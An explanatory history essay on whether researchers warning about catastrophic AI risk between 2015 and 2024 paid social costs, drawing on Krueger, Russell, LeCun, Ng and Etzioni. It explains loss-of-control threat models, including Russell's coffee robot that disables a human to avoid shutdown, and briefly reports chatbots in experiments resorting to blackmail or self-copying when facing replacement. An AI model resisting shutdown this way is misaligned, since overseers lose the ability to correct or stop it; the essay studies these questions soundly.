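# The social costs of warning about catastrophic AI risk in machine learning, 2015 to 2024

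## The researchers who warned, and what a social cost would be

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Between 2015 and 2024, some machine-learning researchers, a few of them very senior, said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Their colleagues disagreed about whether this was true and whether it was wise to say. There are now three competing accounts of that period. In one, the researchers who warned risked ridicule and damage to their careers. In another, their warnings harmed the rest of the field by threatening its funding and reputation. In the third, the heaviest penalties fell on people with different complaints about AI, such as discrimination and surveillance.

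### What the warnings were about

Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. For example, a government might misuse AI as a weapon or a tool of mass surveillance. A catastrophic risk is also existential if the harm would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future.

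In a loss-of-control scenario, engineers give a system a goal, often a score to maximise, that captures only part of what they want. While the system is weak, a slightly wrong goal produces slightly wrong behaviour, and somebody fixes it. A far more capable system could pursue the same goal in ways nobody had considered. It would also have a reason to resist repair, because it could not achieve its goal while switched off. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts the whole Earth into paperclips. Such a machine could understand what its makers wanted and still do this. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, attributes the danger to a system pursuing exactly the flawed goal it has.

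Open Philanthropy found the argument speculative but plausible. It reasoned that humans came to dominate other species through what may be a small advantage in intelligence, that machines might learn and act too fast for engineers to correct them by trial and error, and that machine learning had advanced much further in giving systems knowledge than in giving them suitable goals. It also listed reasons for doubt. Losing control would seem to require a system that plans and acts across many domains, and narrower tools might transform the world first. Progress past the human level might also be slow, since chess programs took decades to get from strong amateur play to beating everyone. Many AI researchers in a survey that Bostrom helped run gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years.

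Two research communities grew up around the harms of AI. AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing severe accidents, including loss of control. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Sceptics here are researchers who held that catastrophic risk was negligible, too distant to matter yet, or harmful to dwell on. Some of them later suspected that talk of extinction was a way to bring about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to suit themselves and burden competitors.

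### The field around 2015

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had only just come out of obscurity. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the program gives good answers. For years the conventional wisdom was that such networks did not work. Then in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet. Even so, David Krueger's memoir *Diary of a Doomer* describes deep learning at that time as a fringe subject with a handful of research groups.

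Money followed quickly. Hinton went to Google and Yann LeCun to Facebook, and in 2015 *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, an interview with Stuart Russell in *Science*, described a "flood of research funding". Older researchers had lived through the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Researchers who had waited decades for their ideas to work had reason to be nervous about anything that might bring on another winter.

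Russell was the most senior of the early researchers who warned. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, he began speaking about the risk in 2013. In January 2015, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted and was first to sign an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of others signed it. But Krueger says in the second part of *Diary of a Doomer* that deep-learning researchers dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition their methods were replacing.

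Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal led the new approach and later shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Krueger remembers all three playing down the danger in the middle of the decade. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, and Hinton left Google in 2023. LeCun remained a sceptic, as did Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who led research at the Chinese company Baidu and compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was also a prominent sceptic, though he had worked on how to stop machines from harming people long before most of his colleagues.

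Krueger, by contrast, was a master's student when he arrived in Montreal in 2013, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried about extinction at the time. He is now an assistant professor at the same university and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. His recollections are among the main testimony that speaking out had a social cost.

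### Three conversations in 2014

Early in 2014, before catastrophic AI risk became front-page news, the charity evaluator GiveWell asked three senior computer scientists about it. The conversations are a useful baseline because nobody involved knew what would follow, though three people are too few to represent the field and GiveWell summarized their answers in its own words.

Russell's description was the bleakest. He said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that for years the idea of machines harming human society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some researchers still thought it a "less than serious" area of study, and some took warnings as an attack on the field by people who were afraid of technology. Russell also gave more ordinary explanations for the neglect.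 Most researchers were busy with problems that mattered in the near future, and nobody had worked out a technical framework for studying distant ones. He had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most of the field was not interested in long-term consequences. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had since looked at the risks and concluded mainly that the technology was too far off to be a present concern.

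Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, largely agreed with that panel. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) records his view that advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He worried more about computer viruses and privacy, pointing out that people have a motive to write viruses, while researchers have little motive to build an AI that threatens society. Yet he could imagine an accident in the very long run. His group had a program that learned language by reading passively, and there was interest in letting such programs send emails or host web pages. He thought a more sophisticated version might become too hard to understand, and that it was sensible for researchers to give such questions at least a little thought.

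Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who became president of the AAAI soon afterwards, doubted the idea of runaway self-improvement, in which each improvement an AI makes to itself leaves it better at making the next. He pointed to a learning assistant he had helped build with US military funding, which could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the standing of safety work than the Russell interview does. Dietterich said the field regarded such research as legitimate, and he cited a study by Etzioni and Dan Weld of how hard it would be to make a machine obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He said the work lacked money because funding agencies preferred research that made AI more capable, and he expected that grants would draw more academics to safety.

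Russell's "less than serious" and Dietterich's "legitimate" seem to conflict, probably because the two men were describing different things. Etzioni and Weld studied how a machine could tell whether an action would injure somebody, which is an ordinary technical problem. Russell was talking about machines more intelligent than people. In 2014 a researcher could apparently work on the first problem without embarrassment but still meet some disapproval for working on the second. In GiveWell's notes, none of the three mentioned anyone who had lost a post or a grant over it.

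### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that July. He argued that AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that a system with the wrong goals could then wipe out humanity. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. In October Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and newspapers worldwide carried simplified versions of the argument. Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation.

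The best-known rebuttal came in November on Edge.org, a website for essays by scientists. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called the fear of a machine takeover a religious idea expressed in technical terms, and said it distracted people from real harms such as the failure to pay those whose data made AI work. Most of the eighteen people who joined the discussion were physicists, biologists, psychologists or writers. Only Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were AI researchers by profession, so the exchange is weak evidence of what the field thought.

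Defenders of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* complained that critics had not engaged with the book. MIRI, a small institute that had long worked on the problem, replied to some of them in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), suggesting that some participants had probably not had time to read it. Brundage's review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, found that mischaracterisations were common. Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people kept bringing up science-fiction films. MIRI and Bostrom had a stake in the dispute, but if they were right, some of the scorn was aimed at a position that the researchers who warned did not hold.

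The camps were close in some respects. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised a survey of published opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that sceptics and believers alike wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and that neither wanted to ban AI research. Alexander had looked for eminent researchers with strong views, so his list cannot show how common those views were. Russell wrote, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted, that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. In October 2015 Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president, published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in a leading computing journal. They urged computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk to be very small and remote. Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, publicised the passage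 in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*. People at the top of the profession could discuss the subject publicly, at least in that careful form.

### Expected cost, treatment and lasting effect

A social cost is a loss that other people impose on someone for stating a view, such as ridicule, exclusion, a lost job or a lost grant. This definition excludes plain disagreement. It also excludes the time a researcher takes away from other projects, one of the obstacles Russell described to GiveWell.

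Arguments about this period often fail to distinguish between what people feared would happen to them, how colleagues treated them, and what happened to their jobs, money and standing, which can all differ. A doctoral student may expect contempt from a supervisor, say nothing, and never find out whether the fear was justified. A professor may put up with years of jokes and still win the field's major prizes. Another researcher may be treated courteously at conferences while hiring committees quietly reject their applications.

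Showing that people expected a social cost requires evidence of what they believed before they spoke or kept silent. Private messages from the time and anonymous surveys are the best evidence. Recollections are weaker, because people tend to remember events in light of how they turned out, and a view that has since become respectable makes a better story if holding it was once dangerous. Showing how people were treated requires evidence of specific words and acts, such as an email, a referee's report or a remark on a stage, with dates and if possible witnesses. It also requires some count of the friendly or indifferent responses, which people are less likely to remember.

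Lasting effects are the hardest to show, because that requires comparing the researchers who warned with others of the same age, specialism and publication record who did not. What happened to Hinton reveals little about what would happen to a student, since fame protects people. Anyone who gave up and left the field is also likely to be missing from the record. And fear can make warning look safer than it is, because if everyone in a weak position keeps quiet, the only people who speak are secure ones, who mostly come to no harm.

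### Silence and mistaken guesses about colleagues

Self-silencing means keeping a view to oneself because one expects a social cost for expressing it. It often leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each believes that few others do.

In a hypothetical department of 100 researchers, 40 privately think that catastrophic risk deserves serious attention. Five say so, and the other 35 keep quiet because they expect ridicule. Anyone who judges by what people say will put support at about 5 percent, though it is 40 percent. The 35 are silencing themselves, and the wrong estimate that everyone shares, including the 35, is called pluralistic ignorance. This underestimate also encourages silence, since a view that seems to have 5 percent support looks riskier to express than one with 40 percent.

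Now suppose that each of the 35 would speak up if 20 colleagues did. Only five are speaking, so the rest can stay silent for years. An organiser who collected signatures in confidence, and published them only on reaching 20, could get all 40 to speak within a week without changing anyone's views. Open letters can work this way, so a sudden wave of signatures is hard to interpret. The signatories may have changed their views, or only learned what their colleagues think.

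Silence is just as ambiguous. In a second department, only five people out of 100 are worried, and all five say so. From outside, it looks the same as the first. In a third, 40 are worried, but 35 of them say nothing because they are busy and nobody asks. People there misjudge their colleagues' views as much as in the first department, but fear isn't the cause. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking people in an anonymous survey what they think, what share of their colleagues they believe would agree, and why they have or have not spoken.

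### Main events, 2014 to 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February to April 2014 | GiveWell interviews Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich |
| April 2014 | The physicist Stephen Hawking, Russell and others publish an article on losing control of AI |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| November 2014 | Edge.org publishes Lanier's "The Myth of AI" |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, releases the open letter on robust and beneficial AI; Musk gives it $10 million for research grants |
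| 2016 | Researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; a top machine-learning conference hosts its first AI safety workshop |
| March 2019 | Hinton, Bengio and LeCun win the Turing Award |
| October 2019 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible*, a book on controlling AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
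| May 2023 | Hinton announces his departure from Google; hundreds of AI researchers sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| October 2024 | Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics |

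## The case that speaking out carried a price

In early 2026 Krueger told a Canadian House of Commons committee that, for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic". He said researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it", and that their silence had delayed public discussion of the risk by years.

Governments and journalists rely on experts to tell them whether a technology is dangerous, and they may take experts' silence as reassurance. The warnings they do hear then come mostly from outsiders, who are easy to dismiss. Krueger described roughly this pattern in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece in New Scientist. He wrote that after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers called them ignorant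 and their worries science fiction.

### Krueger's first years in Montreal

Krueger's memoir is the most detailed account of what it was like to worry about catastrophic AI risk as a student. He arrived expecting that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. He was unsure how people would react to his concerns, so he kept quiet at first.

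The first conversation Krueger remembers took place over drinks. A labmate asked the table what would happen once AI became superhuman, and Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that what came after was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system would probably want to colonise as much of the universe as it could reach, and would have the technology to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into something more useful to it. He thinks they still considered him nuts afterwards. They also seemed surprised that he had a view on the question.

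This is a single anecdote, recalled more than ten years later, and the wording of his answer may have caused the stares as much as the opinion did. But it fits the rest of his account, in which almost everyone he spoke to in those years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

### The mailing-list argument

The whole research group learned of Krueger's views after the publication of *Superintelligence*. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the fears the book had inspired, then posted the interview and a magazine article to the group's mailing list. Krueger replied at length, and by his count the discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. He says the exchange left him irrevocably "out of the closet" as what people would now call a doomer.

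The memoir reprints Krueger's opening message, which is better evidence than the recollections around it. He wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had just released its open letter and a document on research priorities, and Krueger thought the document lacked urgency, probably because its authors wanted wide support. He asked for a "radical refocusing" of research, and thought political change mattered even more, because competing countries and companies would use powerful AI whatever the long-term risk. He quoted the document's explanation of why a system with a task to finish would tend to resist shutdown, and pointed out that researchers still had no satisfactory design for an off switch. He added that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

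An outside source confirms part of this. Krueger's message quotes a correction in which the magazine's writer admits underplaying FLI's interest in superintelligence. It appears at the foot of Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), next to the news of Musk's $10 million gift. Payne's *An open letter to everyone tricked into fearing AI* (2015) linked to the article on the robotics site Robohub on 16 January 2015. The exchange therefore dates from about mid-January 2015 or later.

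The memoir mistakenly describes the article as a criticism of FLI's letter. Popular Science called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and attacked journalists for turning it into a story about killer machines. Krueger remembers the article's general tone correctly, since it was scornful about superintelligence, but Bengio was not circulating an attack on the letter. He had signed it himself by that May, as had Hinton and LeCun, according to the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015).

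The length of this thread counts against the idea that the subject was taboo, since a supervisor who wanted to close it down probably would not have written 11 replies to a master's student. Krueger thought the counterarguments were poor, and he remembers Bengio saying in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Still, Bengio was arguing with him. The memoir leaves out everyone else's messages, so outsiders can't judge how hostile they were, or how the exchange looked to a student who shared Krueger's worry and was deciding whether to join in.

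His remark about a reputable field also counts against a complete taboo, though perhaps less than it seems to, because he was trying to win over sceptical colleagues and had a reason to make the subject sound respectable. Still, it would have been strange to write this if he believed at the time that the subject could end a career.

### From mockery to politeness

Krueger says people mostly stopped mocking him around 2016, when the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first safety workshop at a leading conference gave the subject some legitimacy. He recalls that Bengio went from thinking something like "this is nonsense" to thinking the concern was valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems.

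In a typical conversation at a conference, a stranger would ask Krueger what he worked on, and he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would say that was cool and mention their own field, such as computer vision. If Krueger asked whether they were worried too, they would say "not really". These reactions puzzled him, and he came to feel that people were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing more.

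Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, gave a similar account in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. She said academics felt the suspicion you feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder also pays for a great deal of safety research, so the publication had no obvious reason to make that research look bad.

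But the article also gives reasons for suspicion that have little to do with extinction. Many safety researchers outside universities published on web forums, mainly LessWrong, and avoided peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences. When Krueger asked why, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. He also wrote that some of the claims made on LessWrong led established academics to place its users on "mount stupid", the point at which people know least and are most confident. In an interview, *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, he blamed both people in machine learning and people in safety for failing to understand each other.

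Distrusting work that hasn't been peer reviewed is an ordinary professional standard among academics. It's hard to say how much of the cool reception came from that and how much from the talk of extinction, because the people who talked about extinction often didn't publish at conferences. But Krueger published in the normal way, and people still politely changed the subject.

### Russell's charge of denial

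Krueger was a student describing his own circle. In 2019, Russell made a broader charge in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that with so much at stake, one would expect the great minds of the day to be debating the risk seriously, but he saw "various forms of denial" instead.

Under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" in *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell listed arguments that he had read in articles or heard at conferences and thought hardly worth refuting. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third was that no physical quantity can be infinite, including intelligence, so fears of superintelligence are overblown. *Book Review*,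 on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Russell as saying that all the remarks came from well-known AI researchers.

Russell answered other objections on their merits. The most common was that people can always switch a machine off. Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, and that saying "just switch it off" is like saying one can beat a champion Go program by just putting stones on the right squares. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought it wrong to call attention to the risks, because advanced societies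 have a culture of safety that will deal with them. Russell answered that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

The catalogue is limited as evidence. Russell did not name the people behind the worst remarks, so readers can't tell how typical the remarks were or whether the speakers meant them. A bad argument is also only disagreement, not a social cost. The accusations he quotes come closer to one, since they attack the person who gives the warning. Etzioni, for instance, compared Musk and Hawking to weavers wrecking looms. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in an exchange with Musk that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell answered such accusations by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

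Russell's best-known example is a sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a panel of AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford. The panel wrote that, unlike in the movies, there was no "race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell said that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and that they had done so during a period of very rapid progress. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Because the panel gave no argument for the claim, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looked like attacks on AI. He found this defence strange because it predicted that the field would fail.

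Russell read more into the sentence than it contains. The panel wrote "probably", and a race of robots from the movies is a narrower category than any machine that outperforms people. The panel may have meant only to calm readers whose fears came from films. Even that would support Russell a little, because a group of experts would have answered a technical worry by mentioning science fiction. But tribalism remains his guess, since he offers no testimony from anyone on the panel.

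Russell could be harsh himself. He wrote that reasonable objections to his view might exist but that he had "yet to see such an objection". Slate Star Codex approvingly described him as treating the counterarguments with the contempt they deserved. By 2019, at least, people warning about AI risk were directing some scorn at their critics.

### Why Russell's standing did not settle the matter

Krueger had hoped that Russell's advocacy would end the claim that no serious researcher was worried. It didn't, at least among the people Krueger worked with, because they associated Russell with "good old-fashioned AI", in which people write the rules and knowledge by hand and the machine reasons from them. Russell had co-written the older AI establishment's textbook. Deep-learning researchers had just proved that establishment wrong about neural networks and saw little reason to trust it about the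 future.

Russell's argument may also have sounded old-fashioned to them. He warned about machines that pursue a fixed objective specified by people. The warning applied to neural networks, which are trained to improve a score that somebody chose, but someone who trained networks to recognise photographs could easily feel that it was about other people's machines. In the remedy that Russell's Berkeley group developed, a machine treats a person's commands as evidence of what the person wants and keeps learning about it, rather than relying on hand-written rules.

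Other researchers could discount a warning because the person giving it was too new to the field. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to FLI's letter, told Popular Science that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood its difficulties "a little better" than newcomers did. Experience is a fair reason to give some opinions more weight, but researchers could also use a remark like this to avoid the argument.

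### Yampolskiy on the motives of sceptics

Russell blamed loyalty to the field, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put more weight on self-interest. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argued that people whose careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. He said they fear that any concession could lead to extra costs, regulation or even a ban. He compared the industry to tobacco and oil companies, although he described the sceptics as smart and ethical. He also thought that many sceptics had not read the literature or had met only weak versions of the case for AI risk, and that some disliked the idea of a machine that would make them feel useless.

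In the paper, Yampolskiy describes the response to a 2016 article he and Federico Pistono published about how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Some senior researchers contacted them, worried that such a publication might hurt future funding for AI research. Yampolskiy doesn't identify the researchers or report that they threatened anything.

He also collected more than thirty insults aimed at people who worried about AI, among them "paranoid", "pseudoscientific" and "AI weenies". The list shows that ridicule was common, but it's weak evidence of how colleagues behaved, because he took much of it from a talk by a web developer, Maciej Cegłowski, and more from a Washington think tank that gave "alarmists" its annual Luddite Award.

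The appeal to motive is a weak argument about whether AI is dangerous. A researcher with a grant to protect may still be right that the danger is remote. People on both sides also have motives, and Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if AI safety flourished. A worse problem is that self-interest can explain both denying the danger and announcing it, so an observer learns very little from knowing that somebody stands to profit. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger recalled to Mattila that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction in 2023. They had far more money at stake in AI than any professor, yet some sceptics attributed their signing to self-interest too, and called it regulatory capture.

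Senior people who believe that a colleague's warnings threaten their grants have a reason to discourage that colleague, whether or not the warnings are true. This makes it plausible that people were penalised for speaking out, but it does not show that anyone was. Yampolskiy was himself open to using social pressure. The remedies for scepticism he listed included a suggestion by the risk researcher Seth Baum to "create reputation costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence.

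### Fear for careers

Most of this evidence concerns how colleagues treated the people who warned of catastrophic risk. That evidence is fairly good, because Krueger, Russell and Saphra describe similar attitudes from different positions and some of the remarks are in print. The evidence that researchers feared for their careers is weaker.

Krueger made that claim in a five-minute opening statement and gave no examples. The other two witnesses that hour came from FLI, and all three wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Krueger now runs Evitable, which campaigns for the same thing, and a history of silenced experts helps its case. Having worried early has also become good for a researcher's reputation. By September 2026, leading researchers were routinely putting the odds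 of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent or higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Krueger also wrote the memoir quickly, at a residency that required a blog post every day (*My last 7 blog posts a weekly round up*), and he says he tries to write such posts in one to two hours. The first part implied that Russell began speaking out after *Superintelligence* appeared, and the second part corrected this. The memoir and the testimony are also not fully consistent. If extinction was taboo for most of Krueger's career, it is surprising that by about 2016 strangers at conferences were telling him that his work on preventing it was cool. Perhaps they said so to him in person but would never have risked raising the subject themselves.

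Two sources written before the subject became respectable suggest that people expected trouble. In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico for the conference that led to FLI's letter. The organisers invited no reporters and would not release a full list of attendees, because they wanted people to speak candidly without having their remarks attributed to them. Given the coverage that followed, the organisers may have been thinking of newspapers more than of colleagues. Yampolskiy's list of objections to analyse later included the fear of making important AI researchers angry enough to retaliate. He doesn't say who or how many people raised it.

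None of these accounts names a researcher who lost a post or a grant for warning about AI. Krueger's own career went well, though it might have gone better still if he had kept quiet. He became an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he supervised seven doctoral students, and Mila now lists him as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. But in early 2024 he quit the British government's AI Safety Institute, which he had helped to set up. He told Mattila that one of the main reasons was that he couldn't continue his public outreach while working there. He also thought the institute's work was inadequate to the risk.

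## The case that alarm endangered the field

Some of the remarks that Krueger heard as mockery, and Russell as denial, had serious arguments behind them. Ng, LeCun and Etzioni gave their reasons in public, and their defenders can fairly say that they treated the claim as scientists treat any claim they find weak. Some critics also thought that alarm about extinction did harm, at first by scaring away research funding and later by encouraging bad laws.

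### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng had a technical reason for his comparison with Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he saw no path by which the software his field was writing could "turn evil". He gave the example of machine translation systems, which by then had processed more English and Chinese text than anybody could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

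This is why he thought the work was pointless for now. He accepted that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, just as colonists might one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars. But he didn't know how to do anything useful about it, and said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

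*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng used the line again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. A year later he made the point about jobs more sharply, saying that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious problem of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). So Ng thought AI could cause harm, and that talk of killer robots was drawing attention away from the much closer problem of lost jobs.

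Russell replied that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. He also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared their efforts to a plan to send humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

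The asteroid example addresses Ng's timeline but not his doubt that anyone could do useful work yet. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is, but in 2015 nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared the following year, answered that doubt better by describing problems that researchers could study on existing systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things that its instructions don't mention.

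### LeCun on the drive to survive

LeCun's main argument was that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that evolution gave humans the urge to dominate, but AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

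LeCun posted the article online and then argued with Russell. A reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek the same few things, such as staying switched on. Russell illustrated it with a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee is worth one point and the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent. The robot earns 0.99 points on average if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Any chance of a shutdown, however small, makes pressing the button the better plan, even if the robot has no hatred or instinct for survival.

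LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people who could build a superintelligent machine would be foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He argued that designers would add terms to the goal that ruled out harming people, and add more if they noticed bad behaviour. If that failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. Zador added that disabling the human was only one of a great many solutions, and not a natural one.

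LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this showed a powerful company had in fact given a powerful system the wrong goal. LeCun saw it as proof that people notice such mistakes and correct them.

Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute was about whether people could close the gap between what they want and what they tell a machine to do. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. Bengio thought it was not too early to start on the problem. LeCun replied that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for such a machine.

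Russell's calculation is correct for the robot he described, but it doesn't show that competent engineers would build that robot. Later experiments give his side some support, because some chatbots resorted to blackmail or tried to copy themselves elsewhere when faced with shutdown or replacement. However, Futurism's *Drive to Survive* attributes this behavior to patterns learned in training rather than to anything like a biological instinct.

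The thread also fits the claim that this was ordinary disagreement. Two Turing Award winners and the co-author of the standard textbook traded examples in public, and each side changed its arguments in response to the other. They weren't always polite, and LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, where Russell had said that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". But all of them were so eminent that an insult was unlikely to do them much harm.

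### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to use data to settle what the experts believed. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long records of important work in AI. In its only question, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows (41 percent) who replied.

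| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the figures that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups, which gave 92.5 percent, and treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

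He had other reasons to think superintelligence was far off. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) reports that none of the 8,000 teams that entered scored above 60 percent, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. The test was a reasonable measure, but three years later the institute's own program scored above 90 percent on the multiple-choice part of such a test.

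Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was annoyed to find his answer counted as evidence that he wasn't worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close, and that Bostrom thought the experts' dates were probably too early. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change that are more than 25 years away.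 They suggested that he could equally well have announced that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have given the same answer whether they looked forward to it or thought it would probably kill everyone. The poll is still good evidence for the narrower claim that few senior AI researchers thought the matter was urgent. Etzioni's own position was also milder than the headline. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years.

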